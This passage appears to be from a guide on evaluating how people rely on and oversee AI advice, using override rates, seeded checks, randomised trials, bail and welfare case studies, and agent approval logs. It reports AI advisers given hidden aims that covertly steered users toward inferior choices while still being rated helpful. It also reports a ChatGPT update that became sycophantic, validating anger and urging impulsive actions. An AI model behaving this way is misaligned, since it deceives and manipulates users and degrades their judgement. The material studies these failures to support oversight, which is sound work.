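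Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, the guidance for product teams described earlier, recommends checking whether users can find the sources and explanations meant to help them verify an answer, and whether these aids are reliable. It suggests giving users a task and recording their accuracy, time and satisfaction. Accuracy matters most, because users may like an aid that misleads them. Vorvoreanu suspects that citations discourage checking by making an answer look like a research paper, but Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. The effect may depend on whether people open the sources, which the evaluator can record.

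When people don't check an AI system's answer, the evaluator should ask what made it look right. According to Passi and colleagues, users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. If a caseworker says she didn't check a recommendation because it "looked thorough", she is judging it by the writing.

In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) drew on barriers they had observed in several studies to set three goals for designers: give users realistic expectations, show them when to verify, and make verifying easy.

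### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires are cheap enough to give to every caseworker, and repeating them can show whether attitudes change after an update or a publicised mistake. Ma and colleagues asked participants, before they began their task, how much they trusted AI with data analysis, how much they trusted it without human oversight, and how comfortable they were delegating ordinary and high-stakes work to it. The researchers averaged the four answers into a trust score. The answers were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was 0.82), which suggests the questions measured a single attitude.

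An attitude that is measured reliably may still be a poor guide to performance. In one study of 20 people, participants with higher trust scores were more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with how they had used the AI (0.53), but their work was not measurably more complete or valid. With a sample this small, the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and the quality of the work.

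Participants also misjudged how involved they would be. They rated the role they expected AI to play in their work on the same five-point scale that the researchers later used to code the sessions. Seven of the 12 less expert participants were less involved than they had indicated, and none were more involved. Part of this gap may be due to the question, which asked about their usual work rather than an unfamiliar task.

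Trust ratings predicted behaviour well in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, but participants gave a new rating after every decision. A general question about trust, asked once before any work begins, probably predicts less well what someone will do with a particular claim.

A question about "trust" can also mix several concerns. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports on interviews with 17 scientists, distinguishes kinds of trust involving validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A caseworker who worries about claimants' privacy might give the AI a low score and still accept every recommendation. The office could add a question with a checkable answer, such as "How many of the AI's last 20 recommendations do you think were wrong?" The true average is two, so someone who answers "none" has a false belief that the office can correct.

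### Why satisfaction is not evidence of support

Organisations often ask users whether an AI system is helpful. The answers revealed little in the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues described earlier. The journal PNAS published it in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Each participant used one of three AI advisers: a neutral one, one with a hidden aim, or one with a hidden aim and a set of influence tactics. Nonalgorithmic explains that the hidden aim was set as a score, with 100 points if the user chose a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best one.

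The hidden aim raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight times, and the influence tactics did not reliably add to this. Yet most people still called these advisers helpful:

| Adviser | Called helpful, financial decisions | Called helpful, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

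For emotional decisions, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend, users rated the neutral adviser and the one with only a hidden aim almost the same. Ratings did fall for financial decisions, but a manager with no neutral adviser to compare with would not notice the drop and would probably be pleased with the 86.8 percent.

The ratings may well have been sincere, since an adviser can explain the options clearly and still steer someone to the wrong one. The decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers had profiles of the participants' personalities, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a benefits office. But a satisfaction survey there would have the same weakness, because caseworkers' ratings can't reflect errors they haven't noticed.

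Participants' free comments revealed more than their ratings did. An early version of *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that some participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. For financial decisions, these were 13 percent of people with the hidden-aim adviser, 29 percent of those whose adviser also used influence tactics, and nobody with the neutral adviser. A survey should therefore include an open question, such as "Did anything about the advice seem odd?", and someone should read the answers.

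### Comparing what people say with what they do

Interviews and behavioural records are most useful together when they cover the same cases. Suppose a caseworker in a housing office decides 20 test claims, five of them with planted errors, while the system records which documents she opens. Afterwards she says, "I always check," but she opened the evidence on only five of the 20 claims.

Before mentioning the record, the interviewer goes through the claims and asks what she did on each. She says she checked 16, including the five where she opened the evidence. The interviewer then asks about the other 11. On three, she had read the payslip in a preview window, which the system doesn't record as opening a document. On the remaining eight, she had read the AI's summary and found that it made sense. She counts that as checking, so she wasn't lying. She looked at the evidence on eight of the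 20 claims, which is more than the five on record but far fewer than "always".

People can examine the evidence and still miss the error. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily spotted defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The researchers therefore distinguish between how vigilant people feel, what they do to check the work and whether those checks are effective.

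The planted errors let the office make the same distinction for its caseworker. She says she checked all five claims with wrong advice, but the record shows that she looked at the evidence on two and rejected the recommendation on one. The managers would have found no problem if they had relied on the interview alone. With only the record, they might have ordered her to check every claim, which she believes she already does.

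## Reading decision records from live use

Interviews, observation and test claims cover a few days' work, usually by people who know they are being studied. The housing office's software can record how caseworkers handle all 10,000 claims a month under their normal deadlines. But the records rarely show whether the AI's advice was wrong, so an evaluator has to check that separately.

### What to log

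The office should log six things for each claim, and any of them can mislead.

| What to log | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The advice exactly as it appeared, with the software version | Whether decisions change when the advice does | A recommendation recalculated later may differ from the one on the screen |
| The evidence the caseworker opened, and when | Acceptances with nothing to check the advice against | An open document may go unread, and a preview may leave no trace |
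| Time taken | Decisions too quick for any check | A claim left open over lunch looks thorough |
| The final decision, including referrals and later edits | Overrides and corrections | A caseworker may have reached the AI's answer on her own |
| The reason | What the caseworker thought was wrong | People paste in stock sentences |
| The later outcome, such as an appeal or a repayment | Whether the decision was right | Wrong refusals often leave no outcome |

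The question on the screen also affects what an override means. ZenML's *Designing Human-AI Interaction for Critical Decision-Making in High-Stakes Testing* (2026), a summary of a talk from the language-learning company Duolingo, gives an example from online exams. When software detected headphones, it asked the proctor checking the recording only whether this should count as a violation. A proctor who saw a hearing aid had to answer no, and the log recorded a correct detection as an error. Asking separately whether the detector was right and whether the candidate broke a rule avoids this.

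The housing office has the same problem when a caseworker rejects a recommendation because she knows the claimant's partner has moved out. The screen should therefore prompt her to record whether the AI misread something or she knew something that wasn't in the file. ZenML also warns that many systems record the click on "accept" but not the changes people make afterwards. A caseworker who accepts a draft letter and then corrects the savings limit has caught an error, but these systems would record that she missed it.

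### Patterns by person, case type, workload and hour

The office can use these entries to look for acceptances where the caseworker opened no evidence. If they cluster in the last days of the month, the targets are a likely cause. If they cluster on one type of claim, the AI's summary of those claims may look so complete that nobody reads further. If they cluster with one caseworker, someone should ask her how she works before drawing any conclusion, since she may be reading documents in the preview window.

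*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of an AI adviser in an emergency department. Doctors' use of it fell from 68 to 30 percent over the trial, and each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28 percent. At that rate, a doctor with a 60 percent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29 percent chance four hours later. The odds were also about three times as high for radiology consultations. A log of only final decisions would not have shown these patterns, and an analyst reading it might have assumed that tired doctors who never saw the advice had used independent judgement.

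These patterns don't establish causes. Patients who arrive late in a shift may differ from those who arrive early, and a caseworker who rarely overrides the system may get easier claims. Chance also produces differences. A caseworker with 500 claims a month and a true override rate of 9.3 percent will usually record a rate between 7 and 12 percent, so a month in which one caseworker records 8 percent and another 11 is weak evidence that they work differently.

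### Why an override rate proves little

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that people reject or change. It is easy to measure, and managers may take a rate that looks reasonable as proof that staff are checking the recommendations.

The housing office's caseworkers reject 48 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of right ones. In a month they override 480 wrong recommendations and 450 right ones, which is 9.3 percent of all recommendations. As a result, 90.3 percent of their decisions are right. If they instead overrode 9.3 percent of recommendations at random, they would reject 93 wrong ones and 837 right ones, and only 82.6 percent of their decisions would be right. The override rate would be the same, but the office would make 774 more wrong decisions a month.

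The override rate can also change while caseworkers behave the same way. If a software update raised the AI's accuracy to 95 percent and caseworkers responded to right and wrong advice as before, their override rate would fall to about 7 percent. A manager might blame complacency, when in fact there were fewer errors to reject. Setting a target for overrides would be worse, because the quickest way to meet it is to reject a few recommendations without reading them.

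What the office needs to know is how many of the 930 overrides were right, and how many of the 9,070 acceptances were wrong.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When caseworkers wrongly award benefit, the office may find out later, for instance by finding a wage in payroll data. A family wrongly refused benefit may borrow money or move in with relatives, and nothing in the records shows that the refusal was a mistake. Appeals expose some wrongful refusals, but people who appeal probably differ from people who give up. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

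Much of the research on this problem uses American bail decisions, in which a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant without payment or require cash bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 such cases from a research trial in Utah. In some, judges received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of scores that use a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new arrests.

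When these judges followed a recommendation to release, 11.8 percent of the defendants were involved in new criminal activity within two years. When they overrode it and required cash bail, the figure was 14.8 percent. We can't tell from this difference whether the judges had spotted the more dangerous defendants, because we don't know what the second figure would have been without bail. Some of those defendants may have spent time in jail, where they couldn't be arrested for anything new, so the figure might have been higher if they had gone free. It might also have been lower, because cash bail makes some people more likely to reoffend. Imai and colleagues therefore conclude that raw figures like these can't be used to measure how often judges decide correctly.

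### Judging a random sample again

For benefit claims, the most direct remedy is to have experienced caseworkers decide a random sample again. They should not see the AI's advice or the original decision, since either could sway them.

The sample has to include acceptances as well as overrides, and acceptances are harder to assess because errors among them are rare. If reviewers re-judge 200 of the month's 930 overrides, they will find about 52 percent right, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. If they re-judge 200 of the 9,070 acceptances, they will find only about 11 errors. From those, the office could estimate only that caseworkers accept between 230 and 810 wrong recommendations a month, when the true figure is 520. It can get a better estimate for the same effort by taking more of the sample from suspicious acceptances, such as those where the caseworker opened no evidence,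 and weighting the results to match the full caseload.

Reviewing the AI's advice doesn't replace reviewing people's decisions. In the emergency department, experts rated 99 of 100 sampled recommendations as clinically appropriate. The true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, and the ratings don't show what doctors did when the advice was wrong.

Re-judging also works only if the file contains the answer. Reviewers who work from the same documents will miss facts the documents leave out, such as a partner having moved out, and no reviewer can tell from a bail file whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.

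### When errors or rules change the advice

Sometimes the advice changes for a reason unrelated to the merits of the case. Researchers call this a *natural experiment* because comparing decisions with and without the change gives some of the benefits of an experiment without anyone having to plan one.

In August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a tool that scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. For some time, a software fault caused the tool to treat parts of a family's history as zero, so workers saw the wrong score for some calls. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used records up to the end of 2017 to recalculate the scores and compare them with those the workers had seen.

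The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Calls with the highest predicted risk carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to ignore it. They sent 66 percent of all calls with this label for investigation, but only 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent on almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Later outcomes supported these choices, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores should have been higher and only 15 percent of the others in that range.

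De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the call and look up the family's records, where the missing history was correct. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so recruits who have always had a score might do worse. One reason for caution about the result is that the recalculated score is only a prediction. Another is that it sometimes differed from the original score because officials had updated the family's details since the call. If investigations led to some of those updates, the workers would look more perceptive than they were, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think the updates affected the scores less than the fault did.

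The housing office can prepare for such an accident by saving each recommendation as the caseworker saw it. If the office later discovers that the AI misread a type of payslip for six weeks, it can check what caseworkers did with the bad advice.

The way cases reach decision-makers can create another natural experiment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where the court assigned defendants to bail judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix. It compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 700 out of 1,000, the algorithm releases the 700 with the lowest risk scores. The judge detained some of those 700, so there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. But more lenient judges released similar defendants, and the researchers used those outcomes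 to estimate the missing ones.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. The split is the same in the 2025 journal version of the study. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges would have done better by overriding at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

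The successful and unsuccessful judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates alone could not have distinguished the two groups. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the unsuccessful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The unsuccessful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

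This method needs cases to be assigned roughly at random and decisions to have a clear goal. By law, these judges had to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge with another legitimate aim would score badly for pursuing it. A housing office where caseworkers take the next claim in the queue assigns claims almost at random, and could use the method to compare caseworkers fairly.

A cut-off in the score can also provide a comparison. Judges in Kentucky already saw risk scores, and in June 2011 they began to receive recommendations for defendants below a certain score, but not for others, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). Defendants just above and just below the cut-off were almost equally risky, so a sudden difference in how judges treated them would probably come from the recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis,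 found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame for it. If caseworkers accept advice for the same reason, showing them better evidence won't help much. A cut-off lets an evaluator study only the cases close to it, and doesn't show whether the extra lenient decisions were good ones.

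### Giving the advice at random

Without waiting for an accident, an organisation can show the AI system's advice on a random half of its cases and withhold it on the rest, while people continue to make every decision.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared judges' decisions with and without the PSA's recommendation in 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The counts in their 2024 preprint show why an override rate needs a comparison group. Judges went against the recommendation in 24.5 percent of cases when they saw it, and their decisions conflicted with it in 30.1 percent of cases when they didn't. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and showing the recommendation increased it by only 5.6 percentage points.

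In Utah, the corresponding figures were 51.7 and 57.7 percent. Judges there disagreed with the PSA's recommendations about twice as often as judges in Wisconsin. When they disagreed, Utah's judges were usually harsher than the recommendation, while Wisconsin's were usually more lenient. The two places convert the scores into recommendations differently, which may explain part of the difference. Using either rate as a benchmark for healthy oversight would be arbitrary.

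Random provision also gets round much of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose the housing office shows the AI's advice on 5,000 claims, withholds it on another 5,000, and later learns which awards were right but nothing about refusals:

| | Right awards | Wrong awards |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 3,000 | 500 |
| With advice | 3,260 | 245 |

The office doesn't know how many claimants were entitled to benefit. But because it divided the claims at random, the number entitled should be about the same in both groups, so 260 more right awards must mean about 260 fewer wrong refusals. There were also 255 fewer wrong awards. The advice therefore prevented about 515 wrong decisions, although the office doesn't know how many wrong refusals remain.

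Using this logic, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA did not measurably reduce judges' errors. Their data were interim, so they present the result as an illustration of the method. The calculation requires that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it. It also requires that advice on one case doesn't influence decisions on others. This might not hold in the housing office if caseworkers apply what they learn from the AI on some claims to other claims.

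The researchers also estimated a range for how the PSA would have performed by itself. Compared with the judges, it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have been arrested again. The judges were clearly better overall if unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new arrest, but at lower weights the comparison was inconclusive.

This can be consistent with the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compare judge and algorithm at the same release rate, so leniency doesn't count in a judge's favour. The Wisconsin study counted unnecessary bail as an error, which put the harsher algorithm at a disadvantage. An organisation has to decide whether it wants people to rank cases better than the AI or to set a better threshold, because the same records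 can lead to different conclusions about each.

### Seeded checks

Unlike these methods, seeded checks guarantee many cases in which the advice is wrong, because the office itself plants the errors in live work.

Airport security uses a similar method called *threat-image projection*. Software adds an artificial image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was artificial. This tests whether screeners stay alert when real threats are extremely rare. Testing whether they can resist a machine's wrong advice would also require giving them a false recommendation.

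Duolingo has run such a test on the proctors of its English exam, which people take at home for university admissions and visas. An AI model flags candidates whose typing suggests that they are copying a prepared text, and a proctor watches the recording and decides whether to uphold the flag. In early 2025, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee chose 170 sessions in which neither the model nor the proctors had found anything wrong (*When Machines Mislead*, 2025). They added false flags to these sessions and put them in the normal review queue without telling the proctors. The candidates already had their certified results, so the false flags couldn't hurt them.

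The proctors rejected only 50 percent of the false flags. According to ZenML, they had consistently scored above 90 percent on accuracy checks for genuine cheating. Those checks evidently didn't measure how willing they were to contradict the AI.

Duolingo then rewrote the proctors' guidelines. It removed "irregular typing patterns" from the list of suspicious behaviours, which makes sense because the AI's flag was already based on typing. It also told proctors not to uphold a flag unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second test that July, with different sessions, proctors rejected 71 percent of the false flags. They also rejected 13 percent of the genuine flags, up from 9 percent.

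If the genuine flags were all correct, the proctors' sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.7, so they became both more suspicious and better at telling good flags from bad. But nobody knows how many of them were correct. The tests were also five months apart, and no group kept the old guidelines, so something besides the guidelines may have changed.

Results differed greatly between groups of candidates, which the averages don't show. In the first test, proctors rejected 68 percent of the false flags on Western candidates, 40 percent on Indian candidates and 18 percent on Chinese candidates. In the second, the figures were 87, 58 and 71 percent. Each group contained only 15 to 30 people, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that human review protected some innocent candidates much better than others. The housing office should check its own results for similar differences between groups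 of claimants.

Suppose the office inserts 200 seeded checks in a month, ten for each caseworker, and caseworkers catch 96. The office's catch rate is 48 percent, give or take 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to show the managers that their public promise is false, but ten checks are too few to judge an individual caseworker. Someone who catches five out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. Narrowing that range to 10 points either way would take about 96 checks per caseworker, or nearly ten months at this pace.

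The office also needs to know how much good advice caseworkers reject, which it can work out by combining the catch rate with figures it already has. If the AI is wrong on 10 percent of claims, caseworkers catch 48 percent of its errors and the override rate is 9.3 percent, then *r*, the share of good advice they reject, follows from:

0.093 = 0.10 × 0.48 + 0.90 × *r*

This gives *r* = 5 percent. The calculation depends on a good estimate of the AI's accuracy. If the AI were wrong on 12 percent of claims, *r* would be 4 percent. The calculation also assumes that caseworkers catch seeded errors as often as real ones, which is doubtful if the seeded errors are easier to spot.

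Checks in live work need more safeguards than a study does. The office should build them from closed claims with altered names and dates, and the software must stop every decision before it reaches a payment system or a letter. A conscientious caseworker might ring the claimant, so the phone number on the file must reach someone who can explain that the case is a test. At 18 minutes each, 200 checks a month would take 60 hours. Managers should lower caseworkers' targets to allow for this time, or the checks will add to the pressure the test is meant to measure.

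### Approvals and interruptions

When people work with a chatbot or an AI agent, evaluators have to look for signs of human judgement in the course of the work, because it doesn't produce a list of cases with one recommendation and one decision each.

Coding agents record how often users approve an action and how often they interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

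Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from checking each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the figures can't confirm it, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. About 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow or doing too much.

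Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The lower human involvement on complex work is more worrying. For agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex tasks.

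Approval rates are as ambiguous as override rates. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93 percent of permission requests, which could mean that users never read the requests or that the agent usually asks to do sensible things. The rate also depends on the product's design. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in which a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, reviews each action before it runs, so users see fewer requests. Approval rates from before and after such a change aren't comparable because they cover different requests. It would be more informative to record whether the user opened the changed files before approving them and whether anyone later had to undo the work.

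### Searching conversations for lost judgement

Records of general chatbot use don't even include approvals, so researchers have to infer from the conversation whether the user is still thinking for herself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that the AI could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really her own, or to actions that conflict with her values. For example, a user might ask whether her partner is manipulative, receive an unqualified yes, and send a confrontational message that Claude wrote.

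A version of Claude filtered out technical conversations, such as coding help, and rated the rest from "none" to "severe". According to Anthropic, it found severe potential for false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100 and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Mild cases of each type occurred in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations.

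Rates this low are sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. One in 1,300 is about 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,150 would be false alarms. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones, but an evaluator who uses this method should also report the false-alarm rate. The ratings also describe potential harm, because evaluators can seldom tell from a transcript what the user did next.

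In some conversations, users reported sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretting it, with comments such as "I should have listened to my intuition". Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential, but below average when users appeared to have acted on distorted values or advice. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them remained satisfied.

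In the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why, since the users, the topics they raise and their reasons for leaving feedback may all have changed. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to find out whether people are losing judgement, but most of this data consists of separate conversations.

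### The offloading score

Another approach is to estimate how much of the work a person has handed over. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recorded developers' keystrokes, clicks and screens, and used software to divide each recording into steps. A language model then identified the steps that involved AI and estimated how many steps an average person would have needed to do the same things without it. If the real workflow has *n* steps and the imagined one without AI has *m*:

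offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Suppose a caseworker needs six steps to write a decision letter with a chatbot and would have needed ten without it. Her score is (10 − 6) ÷ 10, or 0.4.

Nobody can observe how the work would have gone without AI, so the score depends on how accurate the model's prediction is. Human judges rated a sample of the predicted steps for plausibility, and more than 85 percent received at least 3 out of 5. The researchers then tested the score on 40 experienced freelance developers, who built web applications with whatever AI tools they liked. Half of them had one hour and the rest had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools when they are rushed, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The score was 0.451 in that group, compared with 0.308 in the four-hour group (*p* = 0.018).

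Simpler measures did not separate the groups as clearly. AI produced 15 percent of the code in the rushed group and 5 percent in the other, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.072), and the developers' own ratings of mental effort were almost the same. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive. With 20 people in each group, that is weak evidence against using the share of AI code, which was three times as high in the rushed group and is much easier to measure.

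A high score doesn't mean someone relied on AI too much. To look for harm, the researchers asked the developers ten questions about how their own programs worked. Those with higher scores understood slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out the 30 percent or so who had relied on AI a good deal and still understood their programs well. Leaving out people who don't fit a pattern is bound to make it look stronger, so the resulting line isn't a sound limit on acceptable reliance.

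Five of the 11 people left out had used AI to build features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model to avoid "one line of thinking". People can still understand less when they hand work over to AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. The housing office could use the offloading score to find caseworkers who leave most of the work to the chatbot, and then ask them to explain a few of their letters.

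### Privacy and the effect of monitoring

The most informative records are also the most intrusive. The software behind the offloading score takes a screenshot whenever the user types or clicks, which in the housing office would capture claimants' bank statements and medical letters. The office could take screenshots only when volunteers work on test claims, and log just the basic entries in live work.

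To protect users' privacy, Anthropic uses a tool that sorts conversations into groups and reports the patterns, so researchers don't read any one person's conversation. As a result, they can't inspect the underlying data to see whether the automatic ratings are right. Anthropic has also run a pilot that gave outside researchers aggregate usage data, which lets them study the patterns but not check individual ratings. An organisation with a smaller system could ask some users for permission to read their conversations and compare human ratings with the automatic ones.

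Records of caseworkers' behaviour need limits too. The office should tell staff what it logs and why, replace names with codes, delete detailed entries after a fixed period and keep individual results away from line managers. Otherwise the measures will soon stop working. Caseworkers who learn that managers count opened documents and track time per claim will open every document and leave claims on the screen while they do other things.

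Scrutiny can also change decisions without improving them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges may have been avoiding decisions that voters could blame them for.

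The housing office would create a similar incentive if its managers questioned every override and never looked at acceptances, because accepting the AI's advice would become the safe choice. Managers should review a random sample of both. They should also announce that seeded checks exist, without identifying the claims, and compare how often caseworkers open the evidence before and after the announcement. If caseworkers open it more often afterwards, the checks may be acting as a safeguard, and the catch rate will describe the office only while the checks continue.

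## Checking the feedback loops between users and the system

The housing office keeps decision records to find out how caseworkers use the AI. The company that supplies the AI may want the same records to train its next version, or to show how accurate the current one is. Either use creates a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which the AI's output changes people's decisions and those decisions change the AI or how people judge it. A loop can also form when a company trains a model to give answers that users rate highly, or when working with an AI gradually changes how users decide cases without it. A one-day user study can easily miss these loops.

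### When decisions become the answer key

To measure the AI's accuracy, the office needs right answers to compare its recommendations with. The cheapest source is the final decisions in its own files, but caseworkers made those decisions after seeing the AI's advice. In a month they accept 8,550 right recommendations and 520 wrong ones. If the office treats their decisions as the truth, the AI appears to be right on 9,070 of 10,000 claims, or 90.7 percent. The more people defer, the better it looks:

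| What caseworkers do | AI's measured accuracy | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Catch every error and reject no good advice | 90.0% | 100% |
| Catch 48% of errors and reject 5% of good advice (as now) | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| Catch 20% of errors and reject 2% of good advice | 96.2% | 90.2% |
| Accept everything | 100% | 90.0% |

The AI's true accuracy is 90 percent in every row. If caseworkers grew tired and caught only 20 percent of its errors, its measured accuracy would rise by more than five points, and a manager might conclude that the latest update had worked.

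The present figure of 90.7 percent is close to the truth only because it counts 520 wrong recommendations as right and 450 right ones as wrong, and these errors nearly cancel out. A developer who studied the 930 overrides to improve the AI would find that almost half were not AI errors, and would miss the 520 errors that caseworkers accepted. Final decisions are also a poor standard for choosing a replacement. A perfect AI would match only the 9,030 decisions that caseworkers got right, so it would score 90.3 percent and appear slightly worse than the current AI.

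Training on people's decisions can also exaggerate their biases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sad, but people said "sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified 65 percent of new arrays as sad. Its answers were correct for 66 percent of the arrays and matched human answers for 69 percent. The same model got 96 percent right when it was trained on the true answers.

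The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on the true answers with 3 percent switched to "sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias without adding to it. When they used random answers, of which 53 percent were "sad", it classified every array as sad. If answers follow no pattern, a model matches them best by always giving the more common one. In the housing office, caseworkers might disagree about late claims after a bereavement and refuse slightly more than half. A model trained on those decisions could refuse nearly all such claims.

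The office can test for this loop by scoring the AI twice, once against final decisions and once against the judgements of experienced caseworkers who saw neither the AI's advice nor the original decision. If the first score rises and the second doesn't, caseworkers are probably deferring more to the AI.

### When approval shapes the model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

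The problem came partly from how OpenAI used feedback. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several *reward signals* rate them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

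OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' approval rather than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

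The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to earn approval will tend to get good ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, suggests the problem is general. As *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises it, sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, but made them trust and prefer the AI more.

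After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To find out, a developer could train two versions that differ only in whether they use those ratings and give both the same sycophancy test.

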